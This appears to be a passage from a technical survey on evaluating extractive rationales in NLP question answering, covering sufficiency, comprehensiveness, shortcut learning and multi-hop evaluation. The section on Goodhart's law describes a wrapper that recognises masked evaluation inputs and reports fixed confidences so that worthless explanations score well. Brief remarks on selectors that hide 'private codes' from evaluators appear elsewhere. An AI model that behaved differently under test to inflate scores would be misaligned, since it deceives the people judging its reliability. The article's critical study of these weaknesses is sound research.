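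Merlin and Morgana are used only in training and testing. In ordinary use, the language model reads the whole document and answers without selecting a span, so premise 1 no longer applies. The score is calculated from error rates over a whole test set, although Parcalabescu suggests that it applies to a single answer. It can support trust that the model generally uses documents, but it doesn't identify which sentence produced a particular answer, such as one about the Aldermere Bridge.

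## Does the answer depend on the span? Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

To find out whether a particular answer depends on a particular sentence, we can delete text and run the model again. DeYoung and colleagues based two of ERASER's measures on this idea. Both use the probability p that the model assigns to its own answer, whether or not that answer is correct:

sufficiency = p(answer | full text) − p(answer | rationale)

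comprehensiveness = p(answer | full text) − p(answer | full text without the rationale)

In question answering, the model is always given the question. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's confidence when it is given only the rationale from the text, and comprehensiveness is the drop when the rationale is removed. A good rationale therefore has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness.

Suppose a model reads the whole bridge passage and gives yes a probability of 0.90. All the probabilities in this table are invented.

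| Rationale | p(yes), rationale alone | p(yes), rationale removed | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lifted ban | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| The repair and the lifted ban | 0.92 | 0.25 | −0.02 | 0.65 |
| The flood and the ban | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| The cycle lane | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

The first two rationales do well on both measures. Negative values mean that the model became more confident after the deletion. This is good for sufficiency but bad for comprehensiveness, since deleting the reason for an answer should not make the model more confident in it.

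If we add a sixth sentence to the passage, "Lorries crossed the bridge every day from 1976," the probability of yes given the full text is 0.95. It is 0.92 with the new sentence alone and still 0.80 with the lifted ban alone, so either is enough for a yes. But if we delete only the lifted ban, the new sentence keeps the probability at 0.93, so the lifted ban's comprehensiveness is only 0.02, almost as low as that of the cycle lane, which has nothing to do with the answer. The probability drops to 0.35 only if we delete both sentences.

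This happens with real data too. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) describes a Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, only one of which the annotator had marked. Given the marked words alone, the model was still fully confident that the comment was an attack. Deleting them lowered its confidence by only 0.001, because the other attack was still there. A low comprehensiveness score therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the rationale.

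Some methods give every word an importance score instead of picking a fixed span. For these, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn, average the results, and compare them with those for randomly ranked words. On BoolQ, attention weights scored 0.525 for agreement with human-marked evidence, where 1 is perfect. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of a text, scored 0.073. But deleting the words that LIME ranked highly lowered the model's confidence by 0.028, compared with 0.010 for attention weights. Both effects are tiny, but they show that a method can agree more closely with people and still pick words that influence the model less.

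### Why a select-then-predict system passes by design

A strict select-then-predict system always has a sufficiency score of zero, which counts as perfect. Its predictor receives only the rationale, never the full text, so the formula subtracts the predictor's confidence given the rationale from itself. The L2X system that identified digits from the position of a single pixel would get this score, and so would Zheng and colleagues' hypothetical system that keeps the first word or two of a review.

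We could get a different first term by giving the predictor the full passage, but it was trained only on extracts, and the system never answers from the predictor's output on a full passage.

Comprehensiveness is more informative here. We can delete the selected sentence from the passage and run the selector and the predictor again. If the selector now picks the sentence about the flood and the ban, and the answer changes to no, the deleted sentence affected the answer. This still doesn't explain why the selector first picked the deleted sentence. The sentence about the cycle lane may have led the selector to favor yes. To test that, we would have to change the cycle lane sentence, but neither measure alters only the text outside the rationale.

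DeYoung and colleagues reported neither sufficiency nor comprehensiveness for select-then-predict systems, which they called "inherently faithful". In a footnote, they added that this assumes the selector and predictor are independent. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, also judged such systems only by their accuracy. The two measures are therefore mostly used for models that answer from the full text and get their rationale afterwards. For these models, sufficiency is a graded version of the check in Jacovi and Goldberg's predict-select-verify design.

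### Confidence in meaningless fragments

A model can also be confident in its answer when the text means nothing to a person. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, using a procedure called input reduction. They left SQuAD passages intact and removed words from the questions one at a time. At each step they removed a word that seemed to matter little to the model's confidence, continuing as long as the model gave exactly the same answer.

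In one passage, the inventor Nikola Tesla receives money from John Jacob Astor for a lighting system but spends it on his experiments in Colorado Springs. The question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The procedure reduced the question to the word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. If we treat "did" as a rationale for the question, its sufficiency is −0.13, which is better than the full question's score of 0.

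The reduced SQuAD questions averaged 2.27 words. People's answers were scored with F1, which measures their overlap with the correct answers. They scored 80.6 with the original questions and 31.7 with the reduced ones. Other participants preferred the reduced questions to versions with words deleted at random only 54% of the time.

The model may hardly use the question, in which case "did" is a faithful rationale and the fault is in the model. Feng and colleagues found some evidence for this. One question asked where the Broncos, an American football team, had practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage named the practice grounds of both teams. "Broncos" was the first word removed, because the model's confidence barely depended on it even in the complete question. Alternatively, the model may never have learned to be unsure about fragments, so its confidence in "did" is little evidence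 of how it handles whole questions. Sufficiency can't distinguish between these explanations, because the model is confident given "did" alone in both cases.

Feng and colleagues then trained the model further to be uncertain about the reduced questions. Accuracy on normal questions rose slightly, from 77.4% to 78.0%, and the reduced questions grew to 4.97 words on average. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. People's score on the reduced questions rose to 51.6. Training on randomly shortened questions had no such benefit.

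This remedy trains the model not to answer confidently from fragments, whereas Hase and colleagues trained models to answer from them by giving heavily masked texts the same label as the originals. The same span could therefore get a poor sufficiency score under this remedy and a good one under theirs, even if the two models treated complete texts identically.

### Comparing with no text and with random text

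Hase and colleagues argue that their objection about unfamiliar input also applies to the measures themselves, since chance factors can affect how far a model's confidence falls after a deletion. They add that testing a separately trained model, as EVAL-X does, avoids this problem, but the results may not describe the model that gave the answer.

Scores can also look good simply because a model leans towards one answer. Suppose a different model gives "yes" a probability of 0.85 given only the question about 1980, 0.90 with the full passage added, and 0.86 with just the sentence about the cycle lane added. The sufficiency of that sentence is 0.04, which looks excellent, but an empty rationale would score 0.05.

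Carton and colleagues therefore divide the loss of confidence by the loss for an empty text. In this example, 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8, so the sentence about the cycle lane preserves only a fifth of what the passage adds. In their data, the correction mattered most for harmless Wikipedia comments. Annotators had marked almost nothing in these because they contained no attack, and the model predicted "harmless" by default. The nearly empty rationales scored as highly sufficient before the correction, but barely better than no text after it. The correction has a weakness, because an empty text is also unlike anything in the training data.

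Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can improve on a new kind of text even when the highlights are random and the model performs worse. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained classifiers on one type of review and applied them to others, using corrected scores on which higher is better for both measures. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, random highlights scored 0.23 for sufficiency on other Yelp reviews and 0.41 on sentences from film reviews. Their comprehensiveness rose from 0.12 to 0.17, while the model's F1 score for the task fell from 96.9 to 86.8.

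Two established gradient methods also scored 0.41 for sufficiency on the film sentences, no better than random highlights. Without that comparison, their rise from about 0.25 on Yelp would have looked like a success. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using a method on new kinds of text only if it beats random highlights, as attention weights multiplied by their gradients always did.

They also tested select-then-predict systems on the new kinds of text. The method of Bastings and colleagues did not differ significantly from a comparable full-text model in 9 of 12 cases. The same was true of FRESH in 5 of 12 cases. Some of these matches mean little because both models did poorly. After training on long film reviews, for example, the first method scored 47.2 on Yelp and its full-text counterpart scored 41.0, though the task was only to choose between positive and negative. The two measures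 did not reliably predict FRESH's accuracy either. Only four of the 36 correlations between its accuracy and one of the measures were statistically significant.

### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, improved both scores while leaving the explanations alone. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. Their method exploits the fact that a computer can easily distinguish a complete text from one with pieces missing. They put a wrapper around an existing model:

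1. A second network examines each input and decides whether it is a complete text, a rationale on its own, or a text without its rationale. In the last two cases, it also guesses which answer the model gave for the complete text.
2. If the text is complete, the wrapper passes it to the original model and returns that model's output.
3. If the input is a rationale, the wrapper reports a probability of 1 for the guessed answer.
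4. If the rationale is missing, the wrapper reports a probability of 0 for that answer.

With a perfect detector, this gives the best possible scores for the model's existing predictions. In the bridge example, where the model's confidence is 0.90, comprehensiveness would be 0.90 − 0 = 0.90 and sufficiency would be 0.90 − 1 = −0.10. The table below shows results for BoolQ, with a tenth of the words as the rationale. It uses the ERASER formula for sufficiency, whereas Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign. Integrated gradients, in the second row, adds up gradients along the path from a blank input to the real one.

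| How the words were chosen | Comprehensiveness, before → after | Sufficiency, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.05 → 0.59 | 0.01 → −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.00 → −0.25 |
| LIME | 0.09 → 0.73 | −0.08 → −0.26 |
| At random | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 |

The model's F1 score on BoolQ was 58.4 both with and without the wrapper. With the wrapper, random words scored better on sufficiency and comprehensiveness than any of the real methods did without it. Hsia and colleagues also obtained high EVAL-X scores with words chosen only to signal the predicted label.

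The result shows that a model can have a good score and a worthless explanation. It doesn't show that published scores are inflated, because ordinary training doesn't reward a model for behaving like this wrapper. The trick may also be harder with whole sentences, because "The city lifted the ban the following spring" looks like normal text, whereas a scattered tenth of the words does not.

A more legitimate way to raise the scores is to search for the highlights that maximise them. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that both measures depend only on the order in which a method ranks the words, and that the score of a ranking is a sum over its steps. A beam search can therefore find a near-optimal ranking without trying every order. It tries each word as the most important, keeps the few best partial rankings, extends each by one word, and repeats.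 Unlike the wrapper, the search doesn't change the model, so the scores still reflect how deleting words affects the model's output. But a high score is no longer independent evidence that the method works, because the method searches for high scores.

A model can also be trained to score well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. In *UNIREX*, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) object that select-then-predict systems rely on "faithfulness by construction" and are never trained for it. They instead train the answering model and the rationale extractor together, with penalties for poor sufficiency, poor comprehensiveness and departures from human-marked evidence. On five datasets, including MultiRC, their best version beat the strongest alternatives by an average of 32.9% on a score that combines faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy.

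This training may teach the model to rely on the highlighted words when it reads a complete text, which would be a real improvement. Or it may only teach the model to treat texts with gaps differently, as Hsia and colleagues' wrapper does. Either change could improve scores on sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

### Training a model to give short, sufficient spans

Sufficient subset training has the same ambiguity. Bassan, Gur and Eliav (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, train one network to produce both an answer and a set of input words that is enough for that answer. What counts as enough depends on what happens to the other words:

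- In the *baseline* version, a fixed blank symbol replaces them.
- In the *probabilistic* version, random words replace them, and the answer must stay the same with high probability.
- In the *robust* version, the answer must survive every replacement within a given range. The researchers used this version only for images.

Finding the smallest sufficient set in a finished network is computationally hard in all three versions, and they prove that even approximating its size is hard. Their network therefore learns to propose a set directly. It first reads the full text and gives an answer, along with a score between 0 and 1 for each word. Words that score at least 0.5 form the set. The network then reads the text again with the other words replaced. Training minimises

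L = L_pred + λL_faith + ξL_card

The first term penalises wrong answers. The second penalises the network if its answer from the chosen words differs from its first answer, and the third penalises large sets. λ and ξ are weights.

On IMDB film reviews, the answer stayed the same in 98.1% of cases when blanks replaced the unselected words, and the selected words made up 29% of the text. With random words instead of blanks, the answer stayed the same in 95.7% of cases, but the selected words made up 50% of the text. When the task was to judge how two sentences relate, the answer stayed the same in 95.9% of cases with blanks, and the selected words made up 39% of the text. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on both tasks.

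Bassan and colleagues compare this with after-the-fact methods applied to ordinary models. Anchors kept only about 1% of each film review, and the model gave the same answer with the rest blanked out in just 40% of cases. SIS reached 97.9% with 23% of the text, so the new method's advantage on film reviews was mainly speed. SIS needed about 15 seconds per review, while the trained network needed about a thousandth of a second. On the sentence task, SIS reached only 49%, though with much shorter sets.

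An experiment with images of digits shows that sufficiency means little without a tight limit on size. With a very small penalty on size, the sets settled at about half of each image. The researchers think this half was arbitrary, determined by the network's random starting values, and that it was probably enough to identify the digit.

The training also allows the private codes that Jethani and colleagues warned about, since the network learns to answer from its own selections. Random replacement words would hide such a code better than blanks, which might be one reason the sets were larger with random words. Bassan and colleagues did not test for a code, and they attribute the difference to random words being a harder condition.

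### Optimising a mask for a finished model

MaRC, the input-mask method of Brinner and Zarrieß, leaves the model unchanged, so the model cannot learn a code or a special reaction to gaps. For each text, MaRC gives every word a mask value between 0 and 1 and adjusts these values to make the model confident of the answer when given the kept words and unconfident when given the rest. One penalty keeps the mask small, and another favours similar values for neighbouring words, so that the kept words form connected phrases.

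On film reviews, MaRC had a sufficiency of 0.028 and a comprehensiveness of 0.518, averaged over rationales of 5% to 95% of the words. It agreed with human-marked evidence better than nine other methods, and only one of them, Shapley value sampling, beat it on both sufficiency (−0.015) and comprehensiveness (0.728). Shapley value sampling adds words in random order and records how the output changes. Brinner and Zarrieß consider its lead unsurprising because the two measures work in a very similar way.

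The same caution applies to MaRC's own scores, because its search also optimizes for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Without the part of the objective that makes the remaining words uninformative, comprehensiveness dropped to 0.304. MaRC's agreement with human evidence is a more independent result, since the search never used that evidence, but it measures plausibility. MaRC can take two to three minutes to process a single text, which makes it too slow for many practical uses.

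### Searching for evidence that matches the full answer

A search for high confidence can exaggerate how sure the model was, as with the hospital note that lost the word "denies". Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-of-Evidence*, guard against this in a search over larger pieces of data. Each candidate set of pieces receives the score

confidence in the original answer + λ · (1 − distance from the original probability) − μ · number of pieces

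They set λ to 1 and μ to 0.05. With the invented probabilities for the bridge passage, the lifted ban alone scores 0.80 + 0.90 − 0.05 = 1.65. Adding the repair date gives 0.92 + 0.98 − 0.10 = 1.80, so the search would include the date. The search begins with no evidence, adds one piece at a time, keeps the eight best sets at each step, and stops when a set is good enough or has ten pieces.

Their main data came from nearly 75,000 stays in intensive care. The pieces were hourly summaries of measurements such as heart rate, and short chunks of radiology reports. The model also always received results from chest X-rays and heart recordings, which do not count as selected evidence. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived. The AUROC for deaths in hospital was 0.806 with all the data and 0.800 with five selected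 pieces. Five pieces preserved at least 98% of the full model's AUROC across six tasks, which included detecting software faults but not question answering.

Without the term for matching the original probability, the average gap between the two probabilities doubled from 0.04 to 0.08, but comprehensiveness improved from 0.111 to 0.137. Choosing rationales by comprehensiveness would therefore have favoured, by a modest margin, the version that described the model's confidence less accurately.

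The original model learned only from complete records, so the objection about unfamiliar input applies here too. Still, the search ran out of steps in 30.2% of cases where the model wrongly predicted a death, compared with 7.2% where it correctly predicted one. A doctor could therefore treat the lack of a short, sufficient set of evidence as a reason to check the prediction.

In one case, the model predicted a low risk for a patient who died. The rationale it selected consisted largely of stable oxygen readings, although the record also showed persistently low scores on a scale of consciousness. Nnamdi and colleagues conclude that the model had overlooked the patient's neurological condition. The rationale helped them find this mistake, even though it was a poor basis for judging the patient.

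## What question answering adds as a test, and where it misleads

A film review often contains both praise and complaints, and people can disagree about which words decide the verdict, so it is hard to say what a rationale for "negative" should include. The evidence needed to answer a factual question is clearer. Only the first sentence of the passage is needed to tell when the Aldermere Bridge opened. That sentence is irrelevant to the question about lorries in 1980, which depends on the ban, the repair date and the end of the ban.

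Question answering lets researchers test a selector in several ways. They can have annotators mark gold evidence, the sentences that support the correct answer. They can ask many questions about one passage, so that a selector that always picks the most prominent sentence will usually be wrong. They can also change a fact, such as a repair date, and know in advance how the answer should change. Changing one detail in a long, mixed review rarely has such a clear effect.

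### The main datasets

Four datasets come up often in this research. The average lengths come from Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues (2020), in *FiD-Ex*.

| Dataset | Task | Gold evidence | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no to a question about a Wikipedia article | Sentences that support the answer | 165 sentences |
| MultiRC | Judge whether a proposed answer to a question is true or false | At least two sentences per question, the same ones for every proposed answer | 14 sentences |
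| Evidence Inference | Decide whether a treatment in a clinical trial increased an outcome, decreased it or made no significant difference | Text that reports the result | 153 sentences |
| HotpotQA | Answer a question by combining facts from several Wikipedia articles | Supporting sentences from each article | 75 sentences per article |

Two other datasets, SQuAD and FEVER, appear below. SQuAD's annotators did not mark evidence, so researchers usually treat the sentence containing the answer as the gold evidence. In FEVER, a claim takes the place of the question, and a system decides whether a Wikipedia passage supports or refutes the claim.

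Most of the results date from 2018 to 2022 and come from networks far weaker than today's language models. The accuracy figures are out of date, but newer models can still learn the shortcuts in the datasets.

### How much text a question needs

Select-then-predict is practical only if a short piece of text can contain the evidence. Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018) checked this by hand for 50 SQuAD questions in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*. The passage contained enough information to answer 98% of the questions. Of those answerable questions, 92% needed only one sentence and another 6% needed two. They also checked 50 questions from TriviaQA, whose documents average 488 sentences. The document contained enough information to answer 88% of these, and one or two sentences were enough for 95% of the answerable ones.

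They then trained a strong model on only the sentence that contained the answer. It scored 85.1 on SQuAD, slightly better than the 83.1 it scored with full passages.

A real system has to find that sentence. Min and colleagues built a selector that scores each sentence separately for whether it answers the question and keeps every sentence above a threshold. They trained it on the known locations of the answers. It kept an average of 1.9 sentences per question, and these included the right one 99.3% of the time. A simple answering model scored 79.8 with the selected sentences and 79.9 with full passages, while a stronger one dropped from 83.1 to 80.6 when given only the selected sentences. They built the selector for speed rather than explanation, and it made the simple model 3.6 times faster.

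Short rationales are therefore realistic for many factual questions, but these are also the questions where the predictor has the least left to do once the selector has found the right sentence. For example, the first sentence of the bridge passage contains only one year, so a selector that picks it for "When did the bridge open?" has practically answered the question.

### Answering from each sentence separately

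*Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) describes a system with no separate selector. Its network answers the question once from each sentence alone and once with no sentence. Each time, it scores every possible answer and takes the highest score as its confidence. The system outputs the answer with the highest confidence and shows the sentence used to produce it as the rationale.

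Training needs only the correct answers, not gold evidence. It minimises

Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/τ)

Here lᵢ is the loss when the network answers from candidate i alone, and cᵢ is its confidence in that candidate. The weights wᵢ add up to 1, so the network can't avoid a loss by giving every candidate low confidence. It reduces the loss by giving higher confidence to sentences that lead to the right answer than to the rest. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour the candidates with the highest confidence.

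In the bridge example, the network might answer no with a confidence of 2 from the sentence about the flood and the ban, and yes with a confidence of 3 from the sentence about the lifted ban. The system then gives the more confident answer, yes. The network's answer from that sentence doesn't depend on the rest of the passage, so the choice of sentence can't pass hidden information to a predictor.

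Premise 2 still doesn't strictly hold, because which sentence is selected also depends on the other sentences' scores. If the sentence about the ban had scored 4, the answer would have been no. But a developer can look at all the scores and see exactly how the sentence was selected, which is not possible with an ordinary selector. The scores don't explain why the network assigned more confidence to one sentence than another.

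The drawback is that the network can't combine sentences, so it can't use the repair date to work out when "the following spring" was. Glockner and colleagues recommend showing the selected sentence in its context, since the network doesn't use any of the surrounding text.

The table gives averages over three training runs. Precision is the share of selected sentences that belong to the gold evidence.

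| Dataset | Accuracy with full text, % | Accuracy with one sentence, % | Precision, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.2 | 90.1 | 80.0 |
| MultiRC | 67.7 | 66.8 | 34.6 |
| Film reviews | 90.1 | 60.6 | 50.1 |

The method fails on film reviews because a negative review can contain many sentences of praise. During training, the network has to either classify those sentences as negative or make less confident predictions about praise in general. It recognised 93% of negative reviews but only 32% of positive ones. FEVER and MultiRC texts rarely cause this problem, since they usually contain evidence for or against a claim but not both.

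The MultiRC result is surprising because a system limited to one sentence did almost as well as one with the full text, even though the gold evidence for every question has at least two sentences. Either the questions need less evidence than the annotators marked, or both systems were using shortcuts.

Glockner and colleagues found that the network tended to answer "true" when a sentence shared many words with the proposed answer, which suggests it was using a shortcut. They also built a simple classifier that received only two numbers: how many words a sentence shared with the question and how many it shared with the proposed answer. This classifier reached an F1 score of 58.1 on the test set, compared with 67.3 for the full-text model and 36.3 for always guessing the more common label. The two word counts were therefore enough to achieve about 70% of the full-text model's improvement over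 guessing.

The full-text model also succeeded and failed on much the same examples as the single-sentence models. It scored 93.3 on the examples that three single-sentence models all got right, and only 11.8 on those that all three got wrong. If it had often combined sentences, it should have done better on the second group.

### What selection costs in accuracy

Other select-then-predict systems have lost more accuracy on these datasets. Jacovi and Goldberg collected results for several systems and calculated how much the error rate rose compared with a full-text model. The table shows their figures beside the increases implied by Jain and colleagues' F1 scores, with error defined as one minus F1.

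| Method | MultiRC, Jacovi and Goldberg | MultiRC, from F1 scores | Evidence Inference, Jacovi and Goldberg | Evidence Inference, from F1 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 31% | 13% | 37% | 74% |
| Bastings and colleagues | 75% | 75% | 85% | 85% |
| FRESH | 0% | 3% | 10% | 19% |

The two sets of figures agree only for the method of Bastings and colleagues. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the underlying networks differ across their table, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. In both sets, though, the loss is smaller for FRESH than for the other two methods.

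A relative increase in error can also look large when the original error is small. On film reviews, the error of Lei and colleagues' method rose by 160% as F1 fell from .95 to .87.

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people can mark the evidence for their decisions without making worse decisions. A large drop in performance therefore suggests that the selector is not doing what people do when they give reasons. It may have dropped necessary text, or the full-text model may have relied on scattered clues that don't fit into a short span.

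### Adding text that should not matter

A question also makes it possible to write text that is clearly irrelevant but looks relevant. Chen and colleagues added such sentences to the test passages. For the question "Where did Super Bowl 50 take place?", they added "The Champ Bowl 40 took place in Chicago." In the bridge example, the extra sentence could be "Lorries could not cross the Aldermere Tunnel in 1980." The correct answer stays the same, and a good selector should leave the new sentence out.

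The table compares a full-text model with the select-then-predict model of Paranjape and colleagues, trained with and without human-marked evidence. Each cell gives the score before and after adding the sentence, averaged over placing it at the start and at the end. SQuAD scores are F1 and the others are accuracy.

| Model | FEVER | MultiRC | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 90.7 → 77.9 | 70.7 → 63.0 | 87.2 → 59.1 |
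| Select-then-predict | 87.8 → 82.6 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 77.1 → 56.5 |
| Select-then-predict with human evidence | 90.2 → 81.4 | 68.7 → 63.7 | 86.5 → 56.5 |

The select-then-predict model without human evidence lost fewer points than the full-text model on all three datasets. This smaller loss gave it a clear lead after the addition only on FEVER. On MultiRC it started below the full-text model and ended at about the same level, and on SQuAD it remained worse.

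The position of the extra sentence strongly affected the result. On SQuAD, the version without human evidence fell to 40.9 when the sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last. The sentence meant the same thing in both places, so something other than its meaning made the difference.

Min and colleagues ran a similar test on SQuAD with their own selector. Their stronger model scored 52.6 from the full passage with a misleading sentence added, and 59.7 from a single selected sentence. Given the sentence that contained the answer, it scored 84.2. Most of the remaining errors therefore came from selecting the wrong sentence, the kind of diagnosis a rationale is supposed to allow.

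Chen and colleagues also found a partial remedy by inserting two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalising the selector for choosing them. This reduced the drop on FEVER from 5.2 points to 0.6 for the model without human evidence, even though the random sentences looked nothing like the misleading ones in the test.

A system that passes this test has ignored one kind of irrelevant text. Its selector could still be making a hidden decision about the answer, since a selector that had already worked out the correct answer would also tend to skip the misleading sentence.

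### Why agreement with gold evidence is not enough

The most common way to score a rationale is to compare it with gold evidence, but as with the beer reviews, a high score suggests only that the rationale is plausible.

FiD-Ex reads the whole article in chunks, writes its answer, and then lists the numbers of the supporting sentences. Because it outputs sentence numbers instead of writing out the evidence, it can't invent a quotation, which earlier models of this kind sometimes did. On BoolQ, its word-level agreement with gold evidence was 57.1, compared with 46.9 for a similar model without the improvements. But because the answer comes first and draws on the whole article, better agreement isn't evidence that the listed sentences produced it. The process resembles Jacovi and Goldberg's predict-select-verify without the verification.

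Low agreement with the gold evidence can also mislead. Lakhotia and colleagues examined 50 BoolQ examples in which FiD-Ex did not match the gold evidence exactly. In 44% of them, the selected sentences adequately supported the answer although they left out some or all of the gold evidence. This can happen because an article often states the same fact more than once, and the annotators marked only one set of sentences. In another 30%, the model selected all the gold evidence plus extra sentences.

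Training a system to match gold evidence can improve the evidence it displays without changing much else. Glockner and colleagues' single-sentence network correctly rejected many wrong answers on MultiRC, but it showed a gold sentence in only 36% of these cases. After training on gold evidence, the best version did so in 80% of cases, while the best accuracy on the task stayed about the same.

To test whether a model needs the gold evidence to reject an answer, they then deleted all of it from the passages and reran their best full-text model. It recognised only 28% of the true answers but still rejected 82% of the false ones. The model answered "false" when it found no support, so a gold sentence displayed next to that answer can be mistaken for the reason behind it.

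The experiment with misleading sentences supports the same conclusion. Training on human evidence raised agreement with the gold evidence on all three datasets, for example from 15.8 to 36.1 on MultiRC. But it also made the selector pick the misleading sentence more often, in 59% of MultiRC cases instead of 36%. The selector may have learned from the human evidence to pick sentences that resemble the question, and the misleading sentences resemble it too.

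Gold evidence is not always the best input for a model either. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) took a model trained on full MultiRC texts and tested it on the gold evidence alone. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 74%, so the rest of the text had been causing some of its errors. The model answered the other 26% wrongly despite having all the evidence the annotators considered necessary, and it would have got about a quarter of those right with the full text.

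When people select the text, their markings can even encode the answer. In E-SNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate, annotators received different marking instructions for each label. A model that also trained on the marked words reached nearly 100% accuracy from those words alone. Carton and colleagues think it probably learned to recognise the label from the way people had marked the text.

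### Questions that can be answered without the passage

If a system can answer from the question alone, almost any sentence will look sufficient. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, measured how often this was possible by training models on data in which either the passage or the question no longer matched the answer. The table compares these models with models trained on the intact data.

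| Dataset | Both | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

In the Children's Book Test, a system reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a missing word in the next one, choosing from ten candidates. A model that saw only the question reached 54% accuracy on nouns, compared with 10% for random guessing. For missing prepositions, a different model did slightly better without the story (56.9%) than with it (55.2%). In Who-did-What, a system must name the person missing from a news sentence. Passage-only results show that it can often guess the name without seeing the question.

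CNN also uses news articles, but its makers replaced names with codes so that models couldn't rely on what they had learned about particular people. This may explain why removing the passage hurt performance more. SQuAD did best in this comparison because its answers are phrases of varying length from the passage. Its low question-only score may slightly exaggerate its quality, because Kaushik and Lipton replaced each passage with random words and scattered possible answers among them. The passage-only result also doesn't mean that models read SQuAD questions carefully, as Feng and colleagues showed with their reduced questions.

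Yes/no and true/false questions are a weaker test because a guess is often right. On MultiRC, always answering "false" is correct 57.2% of the time. The full-text model of Glockner and colleagues was correct 67.7% of the time, so reading the passage and the question added only about ten percentage points.

A rationale can hide a model's reliance on the claim instead of the evidence. In FEVER, certain phrases in the claims often go with one label, so a model can do well without checking the evidence. Other researchers had built a test set in which these phrases no longer help. The single-sentence network scored 65.1 on it, compared with 90.1 on the ordinary test. The network could have selected no sentence, which would have shown that it was relying on the claim, but it rarely did.

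With current language models, a good score without the passage can also come from facts they memorised in training.

### Two facts that a system never combines

Questions meant to require two facts are a less strict test than they seem, because systems often answer them without connecting the facts, as Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) show in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* One of their questions is, in effect, which country became independent when the Cold War began. A system is meant to find the year, 1947, in one sentence and match it to the sentence about India's independence. But if only one sentence in the text mentions a country becoming independent at a particular time, the system can answer "India" without looking up when the Cold War began.

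They call this disconnected reasoning, and they test for it as follows. Suppose a question has two supporting facts, f₁ and f₂.

1. Remove f₁ from the text and record the model's answer and its confidence.
2. Put f₁ back, remove f₂, and record the answer and confidence again.
3. Take the more confident of the two answers.

If this answer is correct, the model could have answered without having both facts together. For questions with more than two facts, the test splits the facts into two groups in every possible way and counts the question if any split gives the right answer.

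XLNet, a large language model from 2019, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA. It could get 54.4 of those points through disconnected reasoning, which means answering without combining the facts. Only the other 17.5 points may have required combining them. A much simpler network had roughly the same number left, so most of XLNet's improvement over it came from better disconnected reasoning. The test shows what a model can do with a fact missing, and the model may still combine the facts when it has both. The 17.5 points don't prove good reasoning either, because they could come from other kinds of shortcut.

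The lorry question has the same weakness. If the repair sentence is removed, a model will probably still answer yes from the sentence about the lifted ban. If the sentence about the ban is removed instead, it may answer no, but less confidently. Taking the more confident answer gives yes, although the model never received both the date and the end of the ban in the same run.

This matters for rationales with several sentences. Trivedi and colleagues point out that a system can find the supporting sentences separately, by matching one to each part of the question. It can therefore select exactly the gold evidence without connecting the sentences, even though the repair and the lifted ban look like two steps of an argument when displayed together.

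Their remedy is to add versions of each question in which some of the supporting facts are missing. A model gets credit only if it also identifies these versions as lacking enough information. This reduced the score a model could get through disconnected reasoning by 19 points. In the bridge example, a system would have to answer yes from the full passage and, when the repair sentence is missing, report that it can't tell. Training with Morgana has a similar effect, but Morgana searches for the most misleading text, while this method removes gold evidence.

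### Answers that no span contains

Sometimes the missing part of an explanation is not in the passage. In an example Min and colleagues give from SQuAD, the question is which famous English Victorian author's papers are in a certain library. The passage names Charles Dickens and Beatrix Potter but doesn't identify Dickens as a Victorian author. A system can select the right sentence and answer correctly, but the fact needed to choose between the two names comes from outside the passage.

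Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, argue that words selected from the input normally don't explain the answer to a commonsense question. One of their examples asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, with the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". Highlighting words in the question doesn't explain why the answer is "have fun". A person supplied the missing step in their own words: "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

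They also tested whether such written explanations are sufficient by themselves. On a version of the dataset with five options per question, a model given only a human explanation and the options was right 68.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% when it was also given the question. An explanation can therefore be useful without being enough to reach the answer. Withholding the question makes this test stricter than the one most select-then-predict systems for question answering face, because their predictors receive the question.

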